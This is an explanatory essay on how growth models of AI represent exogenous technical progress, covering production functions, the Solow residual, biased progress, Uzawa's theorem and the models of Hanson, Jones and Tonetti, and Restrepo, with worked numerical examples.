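# Exogenous technical progress in models of AI-driven economic growth: how it is represented, where it comes from, and whether its rate matters

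## Production functions and the technology term

Exogenous technical progress is improvement in technology that follows a path the modeler sets in advance and that nothing else in the model can change. Many models of economic growth with artificial intelligence include it as a fixed percentage improvement each year. Modelers justify the percentage by pointing to cheaper computing, better energy efficiency and the way costs fall as producers gain experience. The percentage enters the model through an equation called the production function, and judging whether it is reasonable requires knowing where it appears in that equation.

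### From inputs to output

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from given quantities of inputs. The standard textbook example is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output in a year, roughly what GDP measures. K is capital, the stock of machines, buildings, software and so on. L is labour, in workers or hours. The exponent α is between zero and one, and A is the technology term. If A rises by 1%, the same people with the same machines produce 1% more. Economists also call A total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to a weighted combination of all measured inputs. Progress that multiplies total output in this way is called Hicks-neutral, and it is one of several kinds.

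Doubling both K and L doubles output because their exponents add up to one, a property called constant returns to scale. Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this assumption in their survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by imagining a second earth, whose labour and capital would presumably double output. If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26% (the cube root of two is about 1.26), and the next 26% takes twice as many new machines as the last. This pattern is called diminishing returns to capital, and much of growth theory depends on it.

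The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. In the Cobb-Douglas function, it is (1−α)Y/L for labour and αY/K for capital. Firms in a competitive market pay each input its marginal product, since a worker who earns less than she adds will get a better offer from another firm. Multiplying the wage by the number of workers gives a total wage bill of (1−α)Y. Labour's factor share, the fraction of income that goes to it, is therefore 1−α however many people or machines there are. Capital's share is α, so the two payments add up to total output. This lets economists estimate α from the national accounts. Trammell and Korinek note that capital's share in developed countries has stayed at about one third, which is why α is usually set to that value. Pack (1994) explains that α is also the percentage by which GDP rises when capital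 rises by 1%.

Constant income shares are particular to Cobb-Douglas and result from its elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price of machines, firms use more machines per worker, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. In the Cobb-Douglas function σ is exactly one, so changes in relative quantities offset changes in relative prices and the shares stay the same. When σ is below one, economists call the inputs gross complements, and an input that becomes abundant loses income share because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which has few substitutes and took up a larger part of people's income when it was scarce. When σ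 is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes and the one that becomes abundant gains share.

σ for capital and labour is probably lower than the value of one that Cobb-Douglas assumes. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. But studies with noisier data tended to report larger elasticities, as expected if researchers and journals favour statistically significant results. Correcting for that lowered the average to 0.5. Giving extra weight to methods they consider better, such as comparing industries instead of whole countries, lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, though they concede that the choice of methods is partly subjective. Cobb-Douglas is still a convenient way to learn how the technology term works, but it is less suitable for conclusions that depend on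 constant factor shares.

### Technology as a residual

Nobody observes A directly. Economists back it out from things they can observe. In growth rates, the Cobb-Douglas function becomes a sum:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L

Statistical agencies publish everything here except the growth of A, so one can calculate it by subtraction. The economist Robert Solow did this for the United States in 1957, using observed wages and profits to stand in for marginal products. Output per hour of work had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he was startled to find that more capital per hour explained only an eighth of the increase, as Solow (1987) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*. Economists now call the unexplained part, here the other seven eighths, the Solow residual.

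The US Bureau of Labor Statistics repeats this calculation every year. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in private business outside farming grew by 2.6% in 2025, while capital input grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. Weighted by their shares of total cost, the two inputs together grew by 1.7%. The remainder, TFP growth, was 0.8% after rounding, close to its average of 0.9% a year since 1987.

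When a quantity is calculated by subtraction, the remainder includes every mistake and omission. Moses Abramovitz recognised this a year before Solow's exercise. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) found that American output per head had roughly quadrupled in 75 years, while labour and capital per head, combined, had risen by only 14%. Weighting the inputs by their importance in the 1870s raises that figure to 44%, which still leaves most of the growth unexplained. Abramovitz called the gap "some sort of measure of our ignorance" because economists knew so little about why productivity rises.

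Abramovitz also suggested possible explanations for the measured growth in productivity. Statisticians counted hours worked without adjusting for workers' ages, even as people in their most productive years were replacing teenagers and old men. They counted buildings and machines as investment but left out schooling, health and research. A larger economy may also be more productive simply because of its size. Any of these effects would be measured as better technology. Solow acknowledged this too. His 1957 article, quoted in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, an essay published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, applies the term "technical change" to anything that makes the production function shift.

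The economist Edward Denison later tried to sort the leftover into its parts. For 1929 to 1982, when American business output grew by 3.1% a year, Solow's lecture gives Denison's estimates as follows.

| Source of growth | Share of total growth |
| --- | --- |
| More labour, at a constant level of education | 25% |
| More education per worker | 16% |
| More capital | 12% |
| Better allocation of resources, such as people leaving farms for industry | 11% |
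| Economies of scale | 11% |
| Growth of knowledge | 34% |
| Miscellaneous drags | −9% |

After subtracting the contributions of plain labour and plain capital, 63% of growth remains, which the 1957 method would have counted as technology. New knowledge accounts for a little over half of that remainder. The split is rough, because Solow thought the figure for economies of scale very insecure, but it is clear enough that the remainder includes more than new knowledge. A modeller who copies a historical TFP rate of 1% a year into a model is therefore assuming less than 1% a year from new knowledge. A modeller who derives the rate from chip prices has measured only one component of the historical figure.

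Some economists object to aggregate production functions because, they argue, there is no sound way to add lathes, warehouses and servers into a single quantity of capital, K. Solow also had doubts about aggregate data, but he used them because macroeconomics cannot do without aggregates.

### Steady growth

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) works out what happens when A grows at a constant rate g. It assumes that labour grows at a constant rate n and that people save and invest a fixed fraction s of output, net of wear and tear, so the capital stock grows by sY each year.

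1. Divide the production function by L. Output per worker is A(K/L)^α, so its growth rate is g plus α times the growth rate of capital per worker.
2. The growth rate of capital is sY/K. This can be constant only if Y/K is constant, which means that output and capital grow at the same rate.
3. The economy moves towards that state without help. If capital is scarce relative to output, sY/K is high, capital outgrows output, and the ratio comes down. If capital is plentiful the reverse happens.
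4. In the steady state, then, output per worker and capital per worker grow at a common rate, x. Step 1 becomes x = g + αx, and so x = g/(1−α).

With g at 1% and α at one third, output per worker grows at 1.5% a year. The extra half point comes from reinvestment. Technology that is 1% better yields 1% more output, which in time supports 1% more capital, which yields another third of a percent of output, then a ninth, and so on. The series adds up to 1.5. (Anyone who looks up the 1956 article will find a lower long-run growth rate for output than for capital. That is an algebraic slip. Under Solow's own saving rule the two must grow together.)

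The formula fits US data reasonably well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 points of annual growth in output per hour since 1987 to TFP and another 0.3 to a more skilled workforce, which for this purpose acts like technology. Dividing the 1.2-point total by two thirds gives 1.8%. Actual growth was 2.0%, slightly higher because capital grew faster than output.

The saving rate s does not appear in g/(1−α), so it does not affect the permanent growth rate, which, in the words of Solow's lecture, "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense". Higher saving does raise growth temporarily. If labour grows at 1% a year and people save 10% of net output, then in a steady state where capital grows at 2.5% a year, capital is worth four years of output and output per worker grows at 1.5%. If saving then rises to 15%, capital growth rises to 3.75% and growth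 in output per worker to about 1.9%. But capital is now growing faster than output, so each year's saving adds a smaller percentage to the stock. Capital gradually rises towards six years of output, covering half the distance in about 42 years, and growth in output per worker falls back to 1.5%. Output per worker ends up permanently 22% higher than it would have been without the extra saving.

Solow's 1956 article also contains an exception, the function Y = (a√K + √L)², where a is a constant and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is two. As capital per worker grows, output per unit of capital levels off at a² instead of falling towards zero as it does under Cobb-Douglas. If s times a² is greater than n, capital per worker keeps growing indefinitely without technical progress. De La Grandville makes the general point in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* that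 saving affects the permanent growth rate when σ is above some threshold. Estimates of σ below one put the economies that researchers have studied below that threshold.

### Exogenous and endogenous progress

Technical progress is exogenous in these models because the modeller sets g directly. Progress is endogenous when it depends on something the model determines, such as research spending or past production. *The Origins of Endogenous Growth* (Romer 1994) describes the endogenous approach as treating growth as an outcome of the economic system rather than of outside forces. In such a model, a subsidy that draws more people into research could change g.

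Calling technical progress exogenous means only that the model does not explain what causes it. Solow knew that inventions have causes, but he left them out of his model.

There are decent reasons to take the growth rate of technology, g, as given. Trammell and Korinek call the causes of technology growth highly uncertain, and a bad theory of invention may do more harm than an assumed growth rate. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, objected that the early endogenous models required exactly constant returns to capital, since growth fades out if returns are slightly lower and accelerates without limit if they are slightly higher. Pack also finds it hard to distinguish exogenous from endogenous growth theories using aggregate statistics. Probably the best reason is that someone studying the effect of automation on wages, for example, can hold g fixed, vary automation, and be sure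 that any difference in the results comes from automation.

Because g is set outside the model, the model cannot explain a change in it. A coursebook from Reed College lists this first among the shortcomings of the older growth theory. It is a particular problem when modeling AI, which might do research itself and so change g. Solow's 1956 article opens by saying that all theories simplify, and that a simplification becomes dangerous when the conclusions are sensitive to it. By that test, a fixed g is harmless in an AI model to the extent that the conclusions would hold with a different value of g.

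### What AI changes

An economy that produces more output can build more machines, but higher output does not increase the supply of labour. The symmetrical form of the Cobb-Douglas function hides this difference. The later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts from it. The difference also explains the 1−α in the steady-state formula, which is the weight on labour, the input that saving cannot increase. Each round of reinvestment yields only a third of the one before because it adds machines without adding workers to use them.

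AI lets some capital do work that only people could do before. A server that runs software for drafting contracts is capital, since a firm buys it and it wears out, but it does a lawyer's job. To that extent, capital, which the economy can accumulate, replaces labour, which it cannot. A modeller can represent this by raising σ, by raising α, or by adding machines built out of saved output, M, to the labour term, so that L becomes L + M. The technology term can stay in front of the equation and keep growing at g, even though the inputs it multiplies have changed.

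## Neutral and biased technical progress

A technology term in front of the production function raises the productivity of machines and people equally. A modeller could instead attach it to only one of them, since chips have improved far more than people over the past fifty years. The choice makes no difference under Cobb-Douglas, but at the elasticities of substitution that economists usually estimate, it changes who gains from progress and how long the gains last.

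### Three definitions

Economists distinguish three kinds of neutral progress, named after John Hicks, Roy Harrod and Robert Solow. In the table, F is any production function with constant returns to scale, and the return on capital means its marginal product.

| Kind | Formula | If this stays constant | then so does this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hicks-neutral | Y = A F(K, L) | capital per worker, K/L | the wage relative to the return on capital |
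| Harrod-neutral | Y = F(K, AL) | capital relative to output, K/Y | the return on capital |
| Solow-neutral | Y = F(AK, L) | output per worker, Y/L | the wage |

Harrod's version of neutrality is the least obvious. If every worker becomes able to do the work of two and the stock of machines also doubles, output doubles and K/Y does not change. Each machine has as much effective labour to work with as before, so its marginal product does not change either.

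Harrod-neutral progress is labour-augmenting and Solow-neutral progress is capital-augmenting. Hicks-neutral progress augments both factors at the same rate, because constant returns to scale imply that A F(K, L) = F(AK, AL). Economists usually call progress biased if it changes the wage relative to the return on capital at a given K/L.

Under Cobb-Douglas no progress is biased. Put a term b on capital and a term c on labour, and both of them come out to the front:

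(bK)^α (cL)^(1−α) = b^α c^(1−α) × K^α L^(1−α)

Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, show that with a Cobb-Douglas production function, many combinations of capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting progress give the same TFP and the same output. If capital's exponent α is one third, neutral progress of 1% a year is equivalent to labour-augmenting progress of 1.5% a year or capital-augmenting progress of 3% a year. Data on output, wages and profits could not distinguish between the three.

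For any other elasticity they differ. The standard way to show this is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES function. With σ at 0.5, in the middle of the range that economists estimate for capital and labour, it is simple enough to work by hand:

Y = 1 / [ (1/3)/(bK) + (2/3)/(cL) ]

If every variable on the right-hand side equals one, output is also one, and labour receives two thirds of it, as it would under Cobb-Douglas. Suppose the technology then improves in one of three ways, each chosen to raise output by 20% from the same capital and labour.

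| Improvement | Labour's share | Wage | Return on capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hicks: all output × 1.2 | 67% | +20% | +20% |
| Harrod: c rises by a third | 60% | +8% | +44% |
| Solow: b doubles | 80% | +44% | −28% |

Better machines help workers most and reduce the return to machine owners by more than a quarter. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one here, so the input that becomes more abundant loses income share. With σ above one, the biases reverse.

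The table holds the capital stock fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two, but over a longer period people save and invest. In the Harrod case, once the capital stock has also grown by a third, K/Y returns to one, labour's share returns to two thirds, and the wage is 33% higher than at the start. Labour-augmenting progress is therefore biased only until capital has grown by the same proportion.

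### A computer that becomes twice as fast

An insurer uses computers to calculate premiums and employees to inspect damaged houses. If the computers become twice as fast, one could describe the change as more capital, because buying a second set of the old computers would have had the same effect. One could also describe it as more effective labour, because an employee who used to wait an hour for a result now waits half an hour, or as more of everything, because the firm handles more policies with the same staff and equipment. All three descriptions sound reasonable, but the table shows that they have very different implications for wages.

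Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, get a definite answer by dividing production into tasks. The output of task i is

Y_i = ψ_k K_i + ψ_ℓ L_i

where ψ_k is how much of the task one unit of capital can do and ψ_ℓ is how much one unit of labour can do. Both can differ from task to task. Within a task machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper: machines if ψ_k divided by the rental price of capital is at least as large as ψ_ℓ divided by the wage. Between tasks substitution is hard. Jones and Tonetti set that elasticity to 0.3, which means that a large amount of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

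On this account, a faster computer raises ψ_k in the tasks that computers already do, but it doesn't raise ψ_ℓ in any task. The insurer's inspectors get no better at inspecting houses, though their wages may still rise because inspections are now scarce relative to calculations.

Faster computers may also become good enough to take over another task, such as judging damage from photographs. Adding up all the tasks gives an ordinary-looking production function, F(BK, AL), where K is capital and L is labour, but B and A now depend on which tasks machines do. In the simplest case, machines are equally good at every task they perform and people are equally good at all the others. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50% to 55%, B falls by 17% and A rises by 23%, although no machine or person has become better at anything. This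 happens because the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same labour over fewer. An economist looking at aggregate data would see labour-augmenting progress and might conclude that education had improved.

Switching a task from people to machines adds almost nothing to output at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. According to Jones and Tonetti, the gain comes afterwards, as the machines doing the task improve faster than people would have. A faster computer is therefore capital-augmenting in the tasks it already does, but can look labour-augmenting in the aggregate once it takes on new ones.

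This answer depends on dividing work finely enough that either a person or a machine does the whole of each task. Drafting a contract on a word processor, for example, has to be split into at least two tasks: setting down and arranging the text, and deciding what the contract should require. This seems possible for most jobs, though tedious. Where judgement and computation are hard to separate, a faster computer may be more like a faster employee.

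Economists had an older answer, which places the gain in the purchase of new equipment. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, separated this kind of progress from the Hicks-neutral kind. In models of this type, capital accumulates according to

next year's capital = (1 − δ) × this year's capital + q × investment

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and q is the amount of capital that a unit of saved output buys. Investment-specific progress is a rise in q. For example, a thousand dollars buys a better computer than it did last year, but existing computers do not improve. Greenwood and colleagues fitted their model to the US national accounts and attributed most of postwar growth to investment-specific progress.

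The great advantage of the older approach is that economists can measure q from prices. If computers of a given quality become cheaper relative to consumer goods, the rate of decline can be taken as the growth of q. Nobody can observe ψ_k so directly. Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. But they doubt the common assumption in the literature that equipment prices reveal the growth of B, because a price index measures how cheap computing has become, not how many tasks the computing has to cover. They estimate that B has fallen in American private business since 1950 even as machines improved.

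### Uzawa's theorem

On a balanced growth path, output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate. The American economy has long been fairly close to such a path. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa concluded that technical progress on a balanced growth path must be purely labour-augmenting, unless the production function is Cobb-Douglas. According to Casey and Horii, his article contains no clear statement or proof of this theorem. The proof is short when there are two inputs.

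1. Capital and output grow at the same rate on a balanced path, as in Solow's steady state. Say that both have grown by a factor G since some starting date.
2. At that date, output was Y₀ = F(K₀, L₀). Constant returns let one multiply everything by G, which gives G Y₀ = F(G K₀, G L₀).
3. G Y₀ is today's output and G K₀ is today's capital. G L₀ is larger than today's workforce if labour has grown more slowly than output. Write it as AL, where A makes up the difference.
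4. So today's output is F(K, AL), with a technology term on labour and none on capital.

This proves that the labour-augmenting form fits the path, but ruling out other forms requires looking at factor shares. Saving already makes capital grow as fast as output. If capital's quality also improves, effective capital grows faster than output, and with σ below one, capital's share of income falls every year. The growth rate depends on that share, so it changes too, and growth is no longer balanced.

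Hicks-neutral progress fails the same test, because it augments capital as much as labour. In the CES example, suppose A grows at g = 1% a year and people save enough to keep K/Y constant. Capital's share is then inversely proportional to A, so it falls from a third to a sixth as A doubles over about 70 years. Growth in output per worker, which equals g divided by labour's share, slows from 1.5% to 1.2% over the same period and then approaches 1%. The Solow model's constant rate of 1.5% for the same g depends on Cobb-Douglas production.

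Casey and Horii explain that, because of the theorem, a model with only capital and labour can match any two of the following three facts but not all three. American output per person grew at a fairly steady 1.9% a year from 1960 to 2020. Over the same period, the price of investment goods fell by 0.8% a year relative to consumer goods, which they read as capital-augmenting progress. Most estimates of σ are below one.

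Growth is never perfectly balanced, so a slow drift in factor shares probably does no harm in a ten-year forecast. This argument is weaker if the machines in question improve as fast as computers.

### Two ways around it

Casey and Horii keep the aggregate production function and add a third input, which might be land or energy. What they require is that capital can replace it with an elasticity of exactly one. Capital and the third input X then form a Cobb-Douglas bundle, and the bundle combines with labour at whatever elasticity the data suggest:

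Y = F( (A_K K)^α (A_X X)^(1−α), A_L L )

The supply of land hardly grows, so without technical progress the bundle of produced capital and natural resources would grow more slowly than output. Growth stays balanced if capital-augmenting progress exactly makes up the shortfall. In their figures for the United States, produced capital accounts for 76% of the bundle and natural resources for 24%. Produced capital grows at 2.95% a year, the same rate as output, and technical progress adds another 0.8%. Natural resources grow at 0.38% a year, and technical progress adds 0.04%. Weighted by these shares, the bundle's total growth is 2.95% a year, the same as output.

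Casey and Horii chose the last of those numbers, 0.04%, to make the total come out right, rather than measuring it. Their companion paper argues that firms would bring the rates into line by directing research towards whatever is scarce, but a model with rates fixed from outside has no such mechanism. If capital-augmenting progress rose to 3% a year and nothing else changed, the bundle would start growing at 4.6%, much faster than effective labour.

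The evidence for an elasticity of one is limited as well. For capital and energy, Casey and Horii cite a survey of earlier studies with estimates close to one in North America and around 0.8 in Europe. For capital and land, they rely mostly on studies of housing. They call the question open, and add that if no such input exists, the problem may lie with the aggregate production function itself. Their model fits the swings in labour's share of American income between 1960 and 2000 fairly well, but it doesn't explain the fall since then.

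Automation offers a different solution. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, build a task model in which people never get better at anything and all progress takes place in machines. (This is Benjamin Jones. Charles Jones is the co-author of Tonetti.) Machines progress by improving at tasks they already do and by taking over tasks from people. Jones and Liu show that the two effects pull capital's share in opposite directions:

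capital's share = β / Z

β is the share of tasks that machines do, and Z is an index of how productive they are at those tasks. If β is 40% and Z is 1.2, capital receives a third of income. Let machines improve until Z is 10% higher, and capital's share drops to 30%, since cheap tasks take up less of the economy's spending. Let machines also take over another 4% of all tasks, so that β is 44%, and the share is back at a third.

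If the two keep pace, capital's share stays constant and growth can be balanced. The aggregate production function then has a constant term on capital and a rising term on labour, as Uzawa's theorem requires. The labour term rises because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output per worker grows at twice the rate at which the set of tasks done by people shrinks, so growth of 2% a year would need machines to take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year.

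β can't exceed one, so on this path Z can't rise for ever either. That sounds fatal for a model of computers, but Z is an average that gives most weight to the weakest machines. Newly automated tasks start out with machines that are barely worth using. They hold the average down while the older machines go on improving.

This solution seems the more useful of the two for questions about AI, because AI both automates tasks and gets better at them, and Casey and Horii's model has no automation. In this model, labour's share might fall either because automation has sped up or because existing machines are improving more slowly. But since these two forces move the shares in opposite directions, the model can fit almost any change in them. Balanced growth also requires the two rates to match, which Jones and Liu impose in their basic version and derive from firms' research decisions in a later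 one. If AI took over tasks much faster than machines improved at those already automated, capital's share would rise and growth would leave the balanced path.

### New chips and old chips

Jones and Tonetti note in passing that capital-augmenting progress affects all capital, while investment-specific progress affects only new capital. Better software and better chips both increase the computing that a firm can do, but software can also improve machines already in use. For example, code that runs an AI model with half the computation can be sent to every data centre that uses the model, whereas a chip design that is twice as fast doesn't speed up the chips already installed.

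If a company's software becomes twice as efficient, its effective computing power doubles as soon as the update is installed. If new chips become twice as fast and the company replaces a quarter of its chips every year, its computing power is 25% higher after one year and doubles only after four.

The delay matters less when progress is steady. If each year's chips are 40% faster than the last year's, the company's average chip always has about 65% of the speed of the newest, and that average also grows by 40% a year. The lag lowers the level of computing power but not its growth rate. When hardware progress speeds up or slows down, though, the average takes four years to fully reflect the change. The lag is shorter for a company that is expanding quickly, because most of its chips are new.

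Hardware progress also makes old chips lose value. Suppose a chip loses 10% of its capacity in a year through wear and failures, while the same money now buys 40% more computing. The old chip is then worth 0.9/1.4, or 64%, of what it cost. An owner who counted only the 10% loss of capacity would greatly underestimate the cost of running a data centre. Software progress doesn't cause this loss in value, since it improves old and new chips by the same proportion.

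This division has exceptions. Some software methods need a number format that older chips don't support. A better way of training AI models doesn't benefit customers until someone has trained a new model with it, though that may not require new chips.

*GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI and the economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats hardware and software progress separately. Research spending on each raises a separate kind of efficiency, and both feed into a total called effective compute. Epoch AI concedes that reducing all algorithmic progress to a single number ignores how the value of that progress varies with the scale of the computation. Uzawa's theorem applies equally to hardware and software progress. Casey and Horii show that balanced growth depends on the sum of the progress embodied in new capital and the progress that reaches existing capital.

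### When one neutral term is enough

If σ is one, a modeller can combine all progress into a single A without changing the results, provided that she multiplies each factor's rate of progress by that factor's share of income. Progress of 3% a year in machines adds 1% a year to A, because capital's share is a third.

If σ is below one, the same conversion still works for small changes in output, because technology's contribution to growth is capital's share times the growth of b, plus labour's share times the growth of c, whatever the elasticity. The conversion becomes less accurate over larger changes because the shares change. In the CES example, with the quantities of capital and labour fixed, 3% annual progress in machines raises output by 9% after ten years, compared with 10% for neutral progress of 1% a year. After fifty years, the figures are 35% and 64%.

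A modeller who wants steady long-run growth without assuming Cobb-Douglas production can have the technology term multiply labour alone. The Solow model's formula for growth in output per worker, g/(1−α), then holds at any elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, where α is capital's constant share and g is measured TFP growth. This describes the past century reasonably well. Using it for the future means assuming that automation and better machines will continue to offset each other, which is one of the things a model of AI ought to examine.

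A Hicks-neutral term doesn't help with questions about wages, because it always raises the incomes of workers and owners of capital by the same percentage. Progress can favour either group, even in a single year, depending on where it occurs.

Representing technical progress with a single productivity term, A, causes the largest errors when gains are very fast and confined to a few tasks, as in computing. Jones and Tonetti put computers' share of income in American private business at about 3%. If all computers became about a thousand times faster, through ten doublings in speed, but kept doing the same tasks, output would rise by 23% under Cobb-Douglas. Another ten doublings would raise it by 23% again. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between computing and everything else, the first ten doublings would raise output by only 3.1%, and further increases in speed would add less than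 a hundredth of a percent in total. Buying more computers wouldn't help either. Computers could raise output past that ceiling by taking on tasks that people do now, but a single A cannot distinguish this change from an increase in computer speed.

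## Where AI growth models place outside progress

Economists who model AI often put some of the outside progress in places other than the single technology term A. Robin Hanson put most of it in the price of computers. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, put it in the amount of compute an economy has and the amount each task requires. Growth comes to depend on computing in both models, but wages collapse in Hanson's and level off in Restrepo's. Where progress enters the models explains little of that difference.

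### A falling price for computers

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds computers to the Cobb-Douglas function as a separate input. With his baseline exponents, the function is:

Y = A L^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

A and L are technology and labour as before, M is the stock of ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. One can read the missing 0.23 as the weight of an input in fixed supply, such as land.

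Labour has two parts, L = H + U, where H is people and U is machines intelligent enough to take a person's job. Ordinary computers make people more productive, while the machines in U replace them one for one. Output goes to consumption, C, or to new capital:

Y = C + new K + P × (new M + new U)

Hanson sets three paths from outside the model: general technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5% a year, and P, the cost of a computer in units of ordinary output, halves every two years. He does not set the number of computers, because people buy as many as they find profitable.

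Investors buy each kind of capital until its return matches the interest rate, I. For ordinary capital that means a marginal product of I. A computer has to earn more, because it loses value while its owner holds it:

marginal product of a computer = (I + the rate at which P falls) × P

Halving every two years is a fall of 35% a year. (Growth rates in Hanson's model compound continuously, so a price falling at 35% a year is 29% lower after twelve months.)

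This condition decides when machines replace workers. Suppose that a machine able to do one person's job costs $1 million and the interest rate is 5%. If computer prices were constant, the machine would have to earn $50,000 a year, so it would break even against a worker on that salary. If prices halve every two years, it has to earn about $400,000, and a firm does better to hire the worker and wait. If wages stay the same, the machine becomes worth buying after six years, when its price has fallen to $125,000. Until then U is zero. Afterwards the wage has to equal the marginal product of a computer, since investors could otherwise profit by building more of one kind of machine and less of the other.

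### From 4.3% to 45%

The growth formula follows from the production function and the investors' condition.

1. Output growth equals the growth of A, plus 0.25 times the growth of L, 0.5 times the growth of K and 0.02 times the growth of M.
2. The marginal product of K is 0.5Y/K. It stays constant if the interest rate does, so K grows as fast as output.
3. The marginal product of M is 0.02Y/M. It has to fall as fast as P, so M grows at the rate of output growth plus the rate at which P falls.
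4. Before machine intelligence, L grows with the population. Substituting gives

   growth of Y = (growth of A + 0.25 × growth of H + 0.02 × fall in P) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

5. Once machines can replace workers, investors buy them on the same terms as ordinary computers, so L grows as fast as M. Population growth drops out, because investors make up any shortage of people with machines:

   growth of Y = (growth of A + 0.27 × fall in P) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

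With Hanson's numbers, the formula for the economy without machine intelligence gives growth of (1% + 0.4% + 0.7%)/0.48, or 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. With machine intelligence, growth is (1% + 9.4%)/0.23, or 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

None of the outside rates has changed. The numerator rises about fivefold because the fall in computer prices now has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The denominator, as in the Solow model, is the weight on inputs that saving cannot increase. Labour is no longer one of those inputs, so the denominator is smaller, which roughly doubles the result again.

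### Why wages fall with computer prices

Before the transition, wages are proportional to output per person and rise by 2.8% a year. Afterwards they equal (I + 35%) × P, so if the interest rate I is constant, they halve every two years, as P does. The combined workforce of people and machines grows by 80% a year, much faster than output, so output per worker falls.

A higher interest rate would only delay this. People usually demand more interest when they expect their incomes to grow quickly. If the rate rose from 5% to 45% as growth took off, the return required on a computer would double from 40% to 80% of its price, and the wage would double too. Two years of falling computer prices would cancel the gain.

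Human incomes need not fall with wages. If people keep a constant fraction of all capital, including the machines, their income per head grows almost as fast as output. But someone who owns no capital could earn less than they need to live on. Hanson also considers jobs that customers want a human to do, perhaps for the status of being served by a person. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output.

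In this simple version, machines become able to do every human job at once. Hanson's more gradual version ranks jobs from the smallest human advantage over computers to the largest. Computers do the jobs below some boundary, which moves up as computers get cheaper. The human wage equals a computer's marginal product multiplied by the human advantage in the boundary job. Hanson supposes that this advantage is three times larger at the 75th percentile of jobs than at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years, if output per person grew by 22% a year. Over those four years, computers become four times cheaper and the human advantage in the boundary job triples, so wages fall by about a quarter, while output per person more than doubles. Wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, unless the human advantage in the last few jobs is unlimited.

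### In what sense the estimate is conservative

Hanson chose exogenous progress out of caution, though he estimated growth of 45% a year. When a reader suggested that an endogenous model might suit AI better, he replied by email, in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), that endogenous models make it easier to get large changes in growth and that economists agree less about how to build them. He used exogenous growth "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications". With the rate of progress set outside the model, any acceleration has to come from machines replacing people. When he let technology improve with production experience, much less automation was enough for a dramatic acceleration.

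His assumption of diminishing returns is also cautious. Raising all three exponents by 20%, while lowering general technology growth to keep the starting growth rate about the same, cuts the later doubling time from 18 months to less than six months.

Other assumptions raise the estimate, namely that machines do not wear out, that people can build them instantly, and that computer prices keep halving however fast the economy grows. The Cobb-Douglas form raises it too, because if the elasticity of substitution were below one instead of equal to one, faster computers would soon add almost nothing to output unless they took on new tasks. So the estimate is conservative compared with models in which technology responds to growth, but not in every respect. Hanson also cited an extrapolation of past world growth that gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy to start doubling every year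 or two, which has not happened.

### A growing stock of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops the price of computers and sets their quantity directly. He divides production into many kinds of work. For each kind i, the amount done is

X_i = L_i + Q_i / c_i

where L_i is human labour, Q_i is the compute that the economy assigns to this work, and c_i is the compute needed to do what one person does. If no machine can do the work, c_i is infinite. Output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work, with constant returns to scale.

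Two kinds of progress come from outside Restrepo's model. Total compute, Q, grows without limit, and the compute needed for each kind of work, c_i, falls until it reaches a floor above zero. Compute includes whatever energy and robots the machines need for physical jobs. Restrepo calls the fall in c_i algorithmic progress and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which c_i is finite for all work.

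Work is a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only when the amount or price of that work also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow indefinitely while the amount and price of that work both stay bounded. He suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

A small example shows what happens as compute grows. An economy has 100 workers and two tasks, bookkeeping and plumbing, both of which are bottlenecks. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of bookkeeping and plumbing done. Replacing one worker takes one unit of compute in bookkeeping and four in plumbing.

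| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 6,400 | 1,700 | 1 | 6% |
| 25,600 | 6,500 | 1 | 1.5% |

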